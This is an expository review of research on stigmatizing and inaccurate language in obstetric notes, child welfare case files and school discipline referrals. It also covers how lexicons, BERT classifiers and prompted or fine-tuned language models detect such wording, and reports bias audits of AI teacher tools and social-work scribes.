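Notes from childbirth show what kinds of language clinicians use about women in that setting, but they can't show whether clinicians describe women worse than men. Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying stigmatizing and positive/preferred language in obstetric clinical notes*, had annotators read 1,771 notes. The largest category was language that draws attention to a marginalized identity, such as "Dominican unmarried unemployed female". The annotators also marked "poor effort with pushing" and "unsure if patient telling the truth".

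Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, used a trained model to search the notes of 18,646 patients at two hospitals and found at least one category of stigmatizing language in the records of 49%. Gwan, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing Language and the Association with Patient‐Related Factors*, searched for a fixed list of terms and found them for 9% of 1,433 pregnant people with diabetes. The 49% figure depends on a very broad definition, and trained annotators often disagreed about how to apply it. Scroggins and colleagues (2026) report that the annotators agreed on 72% of cases before discussion, which is only fair agreement after correcting for chance. One of their examples of authoritarian language is "cervix unfavorable therefore will start induction with Cytotec", which many obstetricians would call an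 ordinary plan.

Hulchafo and colleagues found open disbelief in the childbirth notes of only 16 patients. Their model was worst at detecting this category, so it may have missed cases.

Stigmatizing language in childbirth notes is also associated with medical complications. In *Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes*, patients whose notes contained it had 1.68 times the odds of a hemorrhage after birth. Staff may respond more slowly to a woman they consider difficult. The language may also follow the hemorrhage, which leads to more treatment, more notes and more occasions for conflict. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know whether the language came before the bleeding.

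### Disabled people

None of the large studies above compares the notes of disabled patients with those of other patients, and none of their word lists includes "wheelchair-bound" or any other term for a physical or intellectual disability. Sun and colleagues excluded 647 patients with dementia because the illness itself might prompt negative descriptions. This exclusion makes sense in a study of race, but it leaves out one of the groups of disabled people most likely to be described this way.

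Some of the evidence on disability is indirect. The credibility study found that severe mental illness was associated with words that cast doubt on a patient's credibility. Medicare, the American public insurance for people aged 65 and over, also covers many younger disabled people, and at least 920 of the Medicare patients in Sun's data were under 65. After adjustment for age, Medicare patients had about twice the odds of a negative description compared with privately insured patients. Disability could explain part of this difference, but so could lower income.

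By contrast, a smaller study reviewed by Barcelona and colleagues found few negative words about patients in 1,608 notes by 55 nurses on a forensic psychiatric ward in Ontario. Researchers scored the words from negative to positive. Eight of the 242 distinct words scored negative, and the notes of 45 nurses scored positive overall. One of the eight negative words was "compliant", so the scores may not match how a patient would read the notes.

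Evidence about attitudes does not show how clinicians describe patients in their notes. The argument in *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry* that pity leads people to disbelieve disabled speakers is plausible, but it is philosophical and not based on a count of notes. The experiment with 75 rehabilitation trainees measured how a stigmatizing note affected them, not how often clinicians write such notes. None of these studies measures how often stigmatizing language appears in notes about autistic people or people with intellectual disabilities.

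Researchers could test fairly easily whether clinicians use "poor historian" more often for disabled patients. A health system that already has diagnosis codes and a program for detecting the phrase could compare how often it appears in the notes of patients with and without, say, a stroke or an intellectual disability.

### Errors in the facts

Much less is known about who is described inaccurately. The 58% error rate in the audit of copied notes covers all patients together, so it doesn't show whether some groups' notes contain more errors.

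Patients can catch some errors that staff can't, since they know what they said and whether they attended appointments. In the survey that Barcelona and colleagues describe, errors were one reason why patients felt judged (608 people), offended (748) or both (1,055). These figures don't give an error rate, because many patients may have found a mistake without taking offence, and patients can also be wrong about what counts as a mistake. Only 2% of respondents were Black, so the survey contains little information about the group whose notes researchers have studied most. Surveys like this are also likely to miss people who can't read their notes without help, including some disabled people.

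Clinicians sometimes treat gaps in a record as a reason to doubt the patient. In one childbirth note, a clinician wrote that a woman had tested negative for tuberculosis, then added that this "did not come from her faxed records". She may have been mistaken, or the records may have been incomplete.

The race and ethnicity labels that researchers use to compare groups can be wrong. A registration clerk typically enters a patient's race, sometimes without asking. In the childbirth study, 45% of patients had no race or ethnicity recorded, so Hulchafo and colleagues estimated it from names and addresses. Random errors in these labels usually make differences between groups look smaller than they are.

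### Bias or confounding

Notes about one group of patients could contain more stigmatizing language than notes about another even if no clinician was prejudiced. The groups might differ in their illnesses, where they receive care or who writes their notes, which statisticians call confounding. A model trained on the notes could learn to associate the group with the language whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause, since training clinicians to avoid prejudice would not help much if the difference arose because the groups went to different clinics.

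Confounding is a serious possibility. In the credibility study, 17.6% of notes on Black patients came from emergency departments, compared with 9.5% of notes on White patients. Trainees wrote 21% of Black patients' notes and 14% of White patients', and substance use disorders were more common among the Black patients' notes. The unadjusted odds ratio for doubting language was 1.55. Adjusting for age, sex, insurance and use of an interpreter reduced it to 1.46, and further adjusting for diagnoses, department and type of clinician reduced it to 1.29. Together, these adjustments removed nearly half of the excess odds. The researchers did not adjust for dementia or stroke, which can make it hard to give a clear history and are more common among older Black Americans than older White Americans. That might explain part of the gap in how often notes use "poor historian".

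Other checks make it less likely that differences in illness explain the whole gap. When Sun and colleagues excluded patients with delirium, substance use or other mental health diagnoses, the odds ratio rose slightly, from 2.54 to 2.88. Himmelstein and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same diagnosis and adjusted for the severity of diabetes and substance use disorders, and the gap remained.

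Studies disagree on how much the language depends on who writes the note. In the 2021 study of the outpatient practice, the odds ratio for quotations fell from 1.94 to 1.48 after the researchers accounted for who wrote each note, and the odds ratio for judgment words fell from 1.56 to 1.25. Black patients had more often seen physicians who wrote this way about everyone. In the hospital Himmelstein studied, however, differences between individual clinicians explained almost none of the variation. Physicians with more years of experience used slightly less stigmatizing language, and male and female clinicians did not differ.

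Somnath Saha, a co-author of the 2021 study, disputes the view that much of this wording is harmless habit. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Physicians More Likely to Doubt Black Patients*, he asks why it would differ by race and gender if it were "just benign word use". This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the words are distributed at random. But the clustering of patients by physician could explain the difference without any prejudice on the writer's part. The result would still be unfair to the patients who get the harsher notes.

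Adjustment can also remove part of what researchers want to measure. Sun and colleagues also reported unadjusted results because insurance and poor health can result from unequal treatment. In the childbirth study, the odds ratio between Black and White patients for language about marginalized identities fell from 2.48 to 1.25 after adjustment for age, marital status, insurance and language. But this category includes remarks that a patient is unmarried, so adjusting for marital status removes part of the difference being measured.

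Clinicians' bias probably explains some of the gap between Black and White patients, but these studies don't show how much. Their biggest limitation is the lack of an independent record of what patients did. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some patients may miss treatment because of cost or distrust. A better test, which none of the studies above used, would compare notes about the same event, such as a prescription that pharmacy records show the patient never collected. Researchers could then see whose notes contain the word "noncompliant" and whose include the reason.

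## Case files and school reports

Social workers and teachers often write about someone to justify a decision that the person may oppose, such as keeping a child in foster care or suspending a pupil. Researchers have studied the wording of these records far less than the wording of clinical notes. Most of the studies are American and compare Black and White families or pupils. They contain little about women and almost nothing about disabled people.

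### Writing for a decision

*Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2022) examines notes from an agency in the American Midwest that tries to return foster children to their parents. Its caseworkers spend about half their time on documentation. They share their notes with the parents' lawyers, the district attorney's office and the judge, and need them as evidence when they recommend that a child go home. In its guidelines for recording family visits, the agency asks caseworkers about the quality of the interaction, any concerns, and how receptive the parent is to communicating with the child's carers. All of these require judgment, so a caseworker who follows the guidelines cannot write a purely factual note.

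One note describes a mother visiting her baby daughter. She kissed the child, changed her clothes and did her hair. Then she "continued to talk about her issues surrounding her case", and the worker "had to remind" her to focus on her daughter. "She talked about her case, and I asked her to focus on her daughter" would describe the same events without implying that the mother is self-absorbed. But a judge may need to know whether this happened once or at every visit, which neither version includes.

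American law also requires the state to move to end parents' legal rights once a child has spent 15 of the last 22 months in foster care, so a misleading description can do permanent harm before anyone corrects it. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, found that families' risks rose and fell throughout a case, for example when parents gained support from relatives or lost a job. A note about a risk may record a single event, such as a child being bullied at school. Someone who reads it later, or trains a model on it, may mistake the event for a lasting danger.

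Case files last much longer than the cases. In England, local authorities must keep the records of each child in their care for at least 75 years from the child's birth, according to CoramBAAF, a membership organisation for adoption and fostering. A collection of these files can therefore contain the vocabulary of several generations. A file from the 1970s might describe a disabled child as "educationally subnormal", which was then an official category.

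### Tone and omission in child welfare notes

In 2022, Saxena and colleagues used a program called VADER to score the emotional tone of 9,719 entries in child welfare notes about 310 families. It rated about 87% of sentences as neutral, 9.6% as positive and 3.5% as negative. The 3.5% is not an estimate of stigmatizing language, because VADER was designed for social media and scores sentences largely by their emotional words. It may rate a factual account of violence as negative and miss a mildly worded criticism, like the one of the mother above.

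Caseworkers can also mislead by leaving things out. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) points out that notes in a neutral tone still reflect the author's choice of details. It also relays an example of two police reports from the same case. One described a home as being in fair condition with food, and the other described it as dirty with no food. Either report would look factual to someone who had not read the other.

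Saxena and colleagues probably chose some of the more careful notes. In 2023, they analyzed 12,391 entries about 462 families, again using notes by staff who work with parents over many months. They avoided investigators' notes, which contained first impressions and sometimes contradictory facts. Even so, some staff recorded far more detail than others. One caseworker frustrated parents by putting their own comfort ahead of holding joint visits, and the researchers learned of this only because a colleague wrote it down. The team advises against using these notes in language tools that predict the risk of maltreatment.

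The word "refused" shows how hard it is to measure judgment in these files. Studies of clinical notes often count it as a sign of stigmatizing language. For their 2022 paper, Saxena and colleagues estimated who has power over whom using a list of verbs in which "refused" indicates that the person refusing has power. A mother who "refused to speak with worker" therefore got a high power score. But parents who refuse a service or a psychological evaluation may face more surveillance, as the 2023 paper acknowledges. Refusing may also lower their rating for cooperation with the agency, a predictor in a risk assessment called WARM.

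Replacing the text with scores would not remove the caseworker's opinion. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) found that caseworkers' biases become part of WARM scores, and that the scores often differ from the risks described in the written notes.

### Mothers and disabled parents

None of these studies measures whether caseworkers describe mothers more harshly than fathers. The nearest evidence is *Stigmatizing Mothers*, which examined the obstetric records of 100 randomly selected patients at an academic hospital system. Some of the records portrayed women as "bad mothers" by emphasizing neglect, selfishness or debauchery. Others discredited what patients said as incompetent, unreliable or hysterical. The study was qualitative and had no comparison group of fathers, so it shows that these judgments exist but not how common they are. Such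 judgments could reach a case file if a hospital refers a family to social services and includes its notes.

Disabled parents in the US are more likely to be reported to child protective services and to have a child removed, according to a research summary by the firm James Bell Associates (2022). This is a reason to study how caseworkers write about these parents, but it is not evidence about caseworkers' wording.

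Suppose the woman with MS from the invented clinical note has a young son. Her social worker might write "mother failed to engage with parenting classes", or "mother attended two of five parenting classes; the room is up a flight of stairs". The first version blames her and leaves out the obstacle. It contains none of the words that medical researchers usually search for, such as "noncompliant" or "claims". If a court takes it as evidence about her ability to care for her son, the consequences could be far worse than those of a similar remark about physiotherapy.

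### Racial differences and language tools

The largest study of child welfare notes is *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services* (Field, Coston and colleagues, 2023). NLP, or natural language processing, is software that handles text. The researchers analyzed about 3.1 million notes that workers in one American county wrote between roughly 2010 and 2020, and looked for words that were unusually common in notes about Black or White families. Notes about Black families contained more words about behavior, punishment and basic needs, such as "belt" and "shelter", and mentioned female carers more often. Notes about White families contained more words about drug use, such as "heroin" and "methadone", and mentioned male carers more often. Much of the difference probably reflects who lived with the children and why someone reported the family.

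To separate style from events, the team compared these words with near-synonyms. Notes about Black families favored "whooped" over "spanked" and "informed" over "stated". Neither choice is demeaning in itself. Workers often repeat what a child or parent told them, sometimes without quotation marks, so "whooped" may be the child's own word. The exact words can be important evidence in a child protection file, so an editor should not replace them with standard English. Field and colleagues also note that software for detecting offensive language is more likely to flag African American English by mistake. Searching these files with such software could therefore make the notes about Black families look more abusive just because workers quoted people accurately.

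The team then tested whether adding notes to a risk model would increase racial disparities. The county's existing tool used data such as earlier referrals and prison records to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. The researchers built one model with 818 such features and another that also used 1,000 words from earlier notes about the child. They tested both on 14,417 cases and treated the top quarter of scores as high risk.

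Across all the cases, the notes hardly changed the results. Among children who stayed at home, the share the model had flagged as high risk (the false positive rate) was higher for Black children than for White children, by 1.1 percentage points when the model didn't use the notes and 0.35 points when it did. Field and colleagues found little evidence that the text made racial bias worse.

The results were less reassuring for the 4,133 cases that had notes. Adding the text raised the overall false positive rate from 32% to 40% and widened the gap between Black and White children from 2.7 to 6.2 points. The model also missed fewer children who were later removed from home, especially Black children. It seems to have treated the existence of notes as a sign of risk, so a family could get a higher score partly because workers had written about it before. The experiment doesn't show how much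 of this, if any, was due to stigmatizing language. Removal is also an imperfect measure of danger, since racial bias may affect the decision.

The clearest disparity appeared when programs searched case notes for people's names. A widely used program, spaCy, found 61% of Black clients' first names and 73% of White clients'. The best program found 96% and 98%. In an emergency, a caseworker might use such a program to look for relatives who could take in a child. If it misses an aunt's name, the child may go to strangers even though the file mentions a relative, and changing the tone of the notes would not prevent this.

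### Care leavers who read their files

Research in Practice's *Good practice in record-keeping in children's social care* reports that adults who grew up in care in England make thousands of requests each year to see their records, to reconstruct their personal histories. The MIRRA project (Memory, Identity, Rights in Records, Access) at University College London studied their experiences. Eleven care-experienced adults helped to run the research, and more than 80 other people took part. According to the university's submission to REF 2021, a national assessment of British research, many care leavers lacked knowledge about their childhoods, and reading their files could change their lives for better or worse.

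MIRRA's findings are about what records mean to people, so they can't show how often files contain stigmatizing language. They do show that a description can still matter decades after the case has closed. Suppose a woman of fifty reads in her file that she was a "manipulative" child. The person who wrote that may have died, and so may the relatives who would have remembered her differently. She may have a right to ask for a correction, but there may be no evidence left to check the description against.

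Many files are incomplete or missing. In The Conversation's *Care leavers trying to access childhood records is distressing and dehumanising*, MIRRA researchers describe heavy redaction of information about other people, including the names of parents, siblings and carers. As with the de-identified hospital notes in MIMIC, redaction can remove names while leaving the writer's opinions in the text.

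### How teachers describe pupils

The largest text analysis from schools covers more than 3.5 million comments in discipline referrals, the forms American teachers fill in when they send a pupil to the school office. *We analyzed over 3.5 million written teacher comments about students*, the researchers' summary in The Conversation, reports that teachers wrote more about incidents involving Black pupils than about those involving White pupils, and used more verbs and negative emotion words. The opposite was true for Asian and Hispanic pupils. Teachers also wrote more, and more negatively, about boys than girls.

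These differences may not be due to bias, because the incidents themselves may have differed. The researchers' examples include "disrespectful", which is a judgment, but also "hurt" and "hit", which may simply record what happened. The differences could also be trivial, since the summary gives no effect sizes.

An experiment described in Brookings' *Educator biases and organizational climates together produce racially disparate school discipline* addresses the second problem by holding the behavior constant. More than 1,300 teachers from nearly 300 schools each watched a randomly chosen video of a boy misbehaving. Boys of different races acted out the same misbehaviors. The teachers described what the boy did and indicated whether they would send him to the principal's office. The researchers rated how much each description blamed the boy, with words such as "disobedient" at one extreme and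 "defeated" at the other. They found evidence that teachers treated the boys differently by race. The studies of clinical notes described so far lacked this control, so the patients' behavior could have differed. All the pupils in the videos were boys, so the experiment can't show whether teachers describe girls differently.

The University of Maryland's *Discouraging Math* reports that 5% of teachers in a California school district made nearly 35% of disciplinary referrals, each averaging about one every four days, and that this group doubled the racial gap in referrals. A model trained on the district's referrals would get about a third of its examples from these teachers and relatively few from teachers who settle problems in the classroom.

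*School Discipline Practices* (2018), a thesis on 86 referrals from one district, is too small to give reliable racial comparisons, but its categories are useful. It distinguishes descriptions of specific behavior from subjective language and from interpretations of a pupil's intent. "Kicked the door twice" would be specific, while "kicked the door to get attention" would also interpret the pupil's intent.

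That distinction matters especially for disabled pupils. If a teacher writes that an autistic boy "refuses to make eye contact", the word "refuses" presents what may be part of his autism as defiance. "Does not make eye contact" records the same observation. Special education reports probably contain many such sentences, but none of the studies above examines them or compares the wording used about disabled and non-disabled pupils.

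### Which medical findings apply here

Models learn from case files and school reports the same way they learn from doctors' notes. The substitution test for stigmatizing language works on any sentence whose underlying facts are available.

The size of any effect on readers is much less certain. Medical students and residents had more negative attitudes toward a patient after reading a stigmatizing note, and a similar experiment could test social workers or judges. The result might differ for judges because they also hear from the parents' lawyer, who has reason to challenge a loaded description. A headteacher who reads a referral may hear only from the teacher.

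The figures on copied text should not be applied to case files or school reports either. Staff probably reuse old assessments, but separate studies would need to establish how often, and whether they copy judgments along with the facts. Word lists from medicine would also need many additions. "Poor historian" is rare outside hospitals, while "failed to engage", "resistant" and "defiant" are more likely to appear in a case file or school report.

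### AI drafting in social work

British social workers increasingly use AI scribes, usually called transcription tools in this field. The name is somewhat misleading, because many of them also summarize, write reports or support decisions, as Global Government Forum's *Transcribing trust* points out. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found them in use for social care in 85 local authorities, according to the Christian charity CARE (2026). Their main attraction is saving time. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said that AI could "almost halve" the time social workers spend on paperwork, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*.

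For its study, published in February 2026, the institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers from 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care. Many social workers were enthusiastic and said the tools saved them time. But the institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Social workers took full responsibility for the output but disagreed widely about its reliability, according to an extract in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*.

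CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. Such a warning may be politely worded, but a court could still count it against a parent who wants a child to come home.

Interviews can show that errors like this happen, but not how often. To measure that, researchers would have to check the AI drafts and the final versions social workers saved against recordings of the conversations. Sam Rickman tested whether models summarize care records differently for women and men, which comes closer to an audit, but his test started from written records, not conversations.

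### AI plans for pupils

Teachers use AI to help write plans for individual pupils. In the US, these include behavior intervention plans and individualized education programs (IEPs), which set out the goals and support for a disabled pupil. Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that reviews technology for families and schools, assessed four AI assistants for teachers and rated them a "moderate risk" overall.

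As part of this assessment, testers checked whether pupils' names affected the behavior plans produced by two of the tools, Google's Gemini and MagicSchool. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), they used the same prompt about a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, 50 times with names typical of White Americans and 50 times with names typical of Black Americans. Each set was evenly split between boys' and girls' names. This is an identity swap in which the name is a proxy for race and sex.

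Common Sense Media concluded that AI-generated plans for pupils with Black-coded names were more punitive overall. Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression for "Annie" and "immediate" responses for "Lakeesha", and it gave no advice on responding to aggression for "Kareem". These few quotations are weak evidence, since a model's answers vary even when the name stays the same, and an immediate response need not be harsh. The pattern across all the plans is stronger evidence. In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney, who directs AI programs at Common Sense Media, said that individual plans for Black-coded names had looked "pretty good" until the team compared the two groups, so a teacher who sees one plan at a time would be unlikely to notice the difference.

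Both companies said they could not replicate the result. Google still turned off its shortcut for generating behavior strategies while it did more testing, and MagicSchool pointed out that it tells users not to enter pupils' names. Leaving out the name is sensible, but it would not help if the teacher's description of the pupil were unfair. The testers kept that description constant, so the test can't show whether a plan would change if the teacher wrote "hits the desk when he can't read a word" instead of "aggressive".

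In its assessment of Gemini for schools, *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), Common Sense Media again warned of subtle biases, this time in lesson plans and activities. Its general guidance, in *AI Teacher Assistants*, is to avoid using AI to generate IEPs, behavior plans, progress reports or 504 plans (which set out adjustments for disabled pupils under American civil rights law), because these documents require information from several sources over a long period, while the tools work from limited information. Torney told Prothero that AI-written IEPs can look misleadingly polished.

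Testing these plans for bias against disabled pupils is harder than testing for racial bias, because a plan often should change when a pupil is deaf, but not because she is called Lakeesha. Testers would need specialists to judge which differences were appropriate. They could more easily keep the disability the same and change only the pupil's sex, or only the wording of the teacher's description.

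## Finding the language in a body of records

A million notes are too many for people to read, so researchers use software to find stigmatizing language in them. Some programs search for listed words, and others use a language model to judge a sentence or a whole note. Many do well on notes like those they were trained on, but their scores can fall sharply at another hospital or in another specialty.

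### Searching for listed words

The simplest tool is a lexicon, a list of words and phrases that may indicate stigmatizing language. A program checks every note against the list and returns the sentences that match. Walker, Thorne and colleagues (2024) built two such lists in *CARE-SD*. They started with 18 labels for patients, such as "junkie" and "noncompliant", and six words that express doubt, such as "claimed" and "insists". They used a program trained on medical text to find the ten most similar words for each, and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to generate further terms and misspellings. They then removed irrelevant words, and also dropped "difficult", "aggressive" and "unstable" because these mostly described illnesses or clinical situations. The final lists contained 127 labels and 58 expressions of doubt, including misspellings such as "addamant" and "alledgedly".

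The team searched 814,548 notes from MIMIC-III and found a listed label in 8,950 of them and an expression of doubt in 3,682. They then read 1,000 matching sentences from each group and judged only 43.9% of the label matches and 31.0% of the doubt matches to be stigmatizing. Forms of "refuse" were the most common label matches, and many only recorded a decision, such as a dying patient refusing resuscitation. Counting every match can therefore overstate the problem by a factor of two or three. Because a search misses any phrase that isn't on the list, it can also lead to an undercount.

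Researchers also disagree about which terms belong on a list of stigmatizing language. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four published lists and counted 321 different terms. Only 45 appeared in at least two lists, and only "unwilling", "noncompliant" and "nonadherent" appeared in all four.

Hand-written rules can remove some false matches. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) combines a 251-term lexicon with rules that classify how a note uses each term. Rules work well for predictable patterns such as "not combative", but it is hard to write a rule that distinguishes a specific refusal from a vague complaint that someone "refuses everything".

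### Classifiers that read the context

A text classifier learns such distinctions from labeled examples. In the usual two-step design, a lexicon search finds possible cases and the classifier labels each one based on the surrounding words.

The most widely used labeled examples come from Harrigian and colleagues, who searched MIMIC-IV discharge summaries for 89 keywords. They kept up to ten words on each side of a match and labeled 5,043 of these snippets, from 4,710 notes. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, on the labeled snippets. BERT converts each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, so "insists" gets different numbers in "insists on leaving" and "his friend insists". A final layer uses the keyword's numbers to choose a category.

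Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is a poor way to score such a classifier. One program that Walker and colleagues tried was 79% accurate at spotting quotation marks that express disbelief, yet it found none of them. It got that score because about four in five of the quotations were harmless. Researchers therefore usually report two other numbers. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are stigmatizing, and recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of stigmatizing sentences that the program flags. The F1 score combines them:

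F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

The table shows macro F1 on MIMIC-IV for the three groups of language that Harrigian and colleagues distinguish. The first column of scores is for a program that gives each keyword its most common label, regardless of context.

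| Type of language | Keyword only | BERT trained on MIMIC-IV | BERT trained on Johns Hopkins notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility and obstinacy | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Compliance | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Descriptors | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Context hardly matters for identifying descriptors, perhaps because a word like "unkempt" is almost always negative. It matters much more for language about credibility, where "claims" may introduce a disputed account or refer to insurance paperwork. A version of BERT already trained on clinical notes did no better than ordinary BERT, so medical vocabulary doesn't seem to be the main difficulty.

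The last column shows the results when the training examples came from another hospital. Some of the errors had clear causes. Intensive care patients are often unable to speak, so notes about them describe relatives more often, and the classifier from Johns Hopkins misclassified these descriptions as descriptions of the patient. It also made errors on psychiatric notes in which patients described their own behavior.

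### Prompting and fine-tuning

Labeling thousands of sentences is expensive. In *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, Chen, Alfred and Cohen (2025) tested whether a language model could label them from a prompt with few or no examples. They used the same 5,043 snippets but reduced the labels to stigmatizing or not. When the prompt just asked whether a sentence conveyed stigma, five small open models had an average F1 of 0.746. A program that flagged every snippet would have scored higher, at 0.78, because about 64% of the snippets were stigmatizing.

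A more detailed prompt pointed to the keyword and listed five features of stigmatizing language, such as questioning a patient's credibility. This raised the average to 0.838, and the best model reached 0.858. With 32 labeled examples added to the prompt, the best score was 0.901. RoBERTa, a much smaller model that the team fine-tuned on 3,543 labeled snippets, reached 0.931. The best prompted model found slightly more of the stigmatizing sentences than RoBERTa did, but also flagged more harmless ones.

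*Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage for fine-tuning. Clinicians labeled 1,015 passages from childbirth notes at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, as stigmatizing, neutral or "privileging" (favorable to the patient). A fine-tuned model, GatorTron, scored 0.96 on held-out passages, while the best prompted model, with about 200 times as many parameters, scored 0.87.

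Xavier and colleagues got much worse results. They tested small Llama models, without fine-tuning, on 3,643 clinical notes, about half of which contained stigmatizing language. The best setup classified 70.2% of the notes correctly. It caught 94.1% of the stigmatizing notes but also flagged more than half of the others, often because it mistook a detailed account of a severe illness for a judgment of the patient. When given no examples, the smallest model caught only 2% of the stigmatizing notes.

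Including six examples in the prompt made the larger model flag far more notes. At the same temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are), its sensitivity, the share of stigmatizing notes it flagged, rose from 15.2% to 94.1%, while the share of harmless notes it correctly left unflagged fell from 98.3% to 47.4%. Changing the temperature made little difference to accuracy.

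In addiction care, *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (Sethi, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on whole notes from MIMIC-III. Fine-tuning scored a macro F1 of 0.970, prompting with written guidelines 0.890, and a keyword search 0.680. The keyword score is probably too low. The team had found its stigmatizing notes with a keyword search, and about 90% of the notes with a listed term were labeled stigmatizing, so flagging every note with a listed term would have scored about 0.95. The keyword program in the comparison checked one word at a time, so it probably missed phrases such as "alcohol abuse".

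Keyword search was also far faster, taking less than a thousandth of a second per note, compared with 4.8 seconds for the fine-tuned model. The model would take about eight weeks to process a million notes one at a time.

### Why the studies disagree

Results for prompting differ largely because models got different amounts of help. When Xavier and colleagues prompted without examples, they neither defined stigmatizing language nor pointed to a word. In the experiments by Landi and colleagues, just naming the keyword raised one model's score from 0.34 to 0.78. Judging one marked word in a short passage is also easier than judging a whole note.

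The advantage of fine-tuning depends on which records researchers use to test the model. Landi's GatorTron, fine-tuned on childbirth notes, fell from 0.96 to 0.66 when tested on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. The best prompted model scored 0.62 there, so most of the advantage had disappeared. In the childbirth notes, "difficult" could describe a delivery, while in MIMIC-IV it could describe a patient, as in "difficult historian". A model fine-tuned on the more varied MIMIC-IV passages lost less when tested on childbirth notes, falling from 0.80 to 0.71.

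The addiction model, by contrast, did about as well on notes from the University of Wisconsin as on its own test set, as long as half of the notes contained stigmatizing language. Its task varied less between hospitals, because "alcohol abuse" means much the same in Boston and Wisconsin. Sethi and colleagues also labeled both collections with the same word list and rules. The result shows that the model can apply those rules at a second hospital, but not that patients or other clinicians there would agree with the labels.

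All of these studies used open models from early 2025 or before, partly because the MIMIC agreement restricts sending notes to outside companies. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable and may need less guidance in the prompt. A hospital that wants to use a detector should still label some of its own notes and test the detector on them.

### Detectors that work better for some groups

Chen and colleagues also checked whether their detectors worked equally well for different patients. The share of stigmatizing sentences that a fine-tuned model caught differed between women and men by up to 5.1 percentage points. The researchers compared each age and racial group with the median group, and found gaps of up to 10.8 points for age and 6.4 points for race. The gaps for the prompted models were all below 1.6 points.

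One possible explanation is that fine-tuned models learned clues to a patient's age or background. In the labeled data, 72% of snippets about people aged 26 to 50 were stigmatizing, compared with 55% for those over 75. But some groups were very small. Only 69 stigmatizing snippets were about Asian patients, so one more miss would change that group's miss rate by more than a percentage point. The study didn't compare disabled and non-disabled patients.

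A detector that works better on some groups' records than on others can create or hide a difference between those groups. In *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools*, Walker, Love and colleagues (2025) ran the detectors from the earlier project on the notes of 11,630 MIMIC-III patients. The detectors flagged doubting language in men's notes at 1.25 times the rate in women's notes, whereas some earlier work had found more doubt about women. The researchers suggest that alcohol and drug problems, which are more common among men, may explain this. Clinicians often express doubt about how much a patient drinks ("supposedly three weeks ago"). But the word "alcohol" was a strong predictor of doubt in the labeled sentences, so the detector may also flag too many sentences about drinking. Telling these explanations apart would require checking a sample of flagged and unflagged sentences for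 each sex.

### Who labels the examples

A classifier learns the judgments of the people who label its examples. For Walker and colleagues, these were a physician assistant and a behavioral data scientist. They agreed on 87% of a shared set of sentences, but two people can agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

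If two annotators each marked half the sentences as stigmatizing at random, they would agree on half of them. Correcting the observed 87% agreement for chance gives a kappa of (0.87 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.74, the value the team reported for labels. Their classifiers were 81% accurate for labels and 86% for doubt. Further improvement would be hard to measure because the annotators disagreed on 13% of the sentences.

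Harrigian's team had higher agreement, with kappa above 0.75 in the first round. After that, one person labeled some batches alone. High agreement shows that people applied the instructions consistently, but the instructions differ between studies. Harrigian's scheme counts a remark that a patient's family is inflexible, while Landi's treats terms about relatives as neutral. Even a detector that applies one scheme perfectly will therefore make errors when judged by the other.

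The labels also reflect a professional point of view. Landi's clinicians marked as stigmatizing a childbirth passage that describes a woman as "unwilling to continue" having her labor induced, then mentions that she has been in pain for hours and wants to deliver. Another clinician might consider this a fair record of her decision and her reason. The woman might object to "unwilling", or to something else in the note that no one labeled. Landi and colleagues acknowledge that they captured only clinicians' views. None of these detection studies had patients label the examples, and none reports a separate score for language about physical or intellectual disability.

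### Why published rates differ so much

Published estimates of how common stigmatizing language is range from under 1% of notes to more than half. Himmelstein's team found it in 2.5% of admission notes. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with 18.4% in a 2023 study by Weiner and colleagues. Chen and colleagues cite the same study for rates of 42.8% to 59.1% in certain kinds of notes. Most of these figures can be correct at the same time because they measure different things.

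| Study | What the researchers searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sethi and colleagues | Intensive care notes in Wisconsin, for terms about addiction | 0.72% of notes |
| Himmelstein and colleagues | Admission notes, for terms about diabetes, substance use and chronic pain | 2.5% of notes |
| Weiner and colleagues | Notes on patients with substance use disorders | 18.4% of notes |
| Weiner and colleagues | The same study's admission notes, consultations and discharge summaries | 42.8% to 59.1% of notes |
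| Hulchafo and colleagues | Childbirth notes, for a broad set of categories | 49% of patients |

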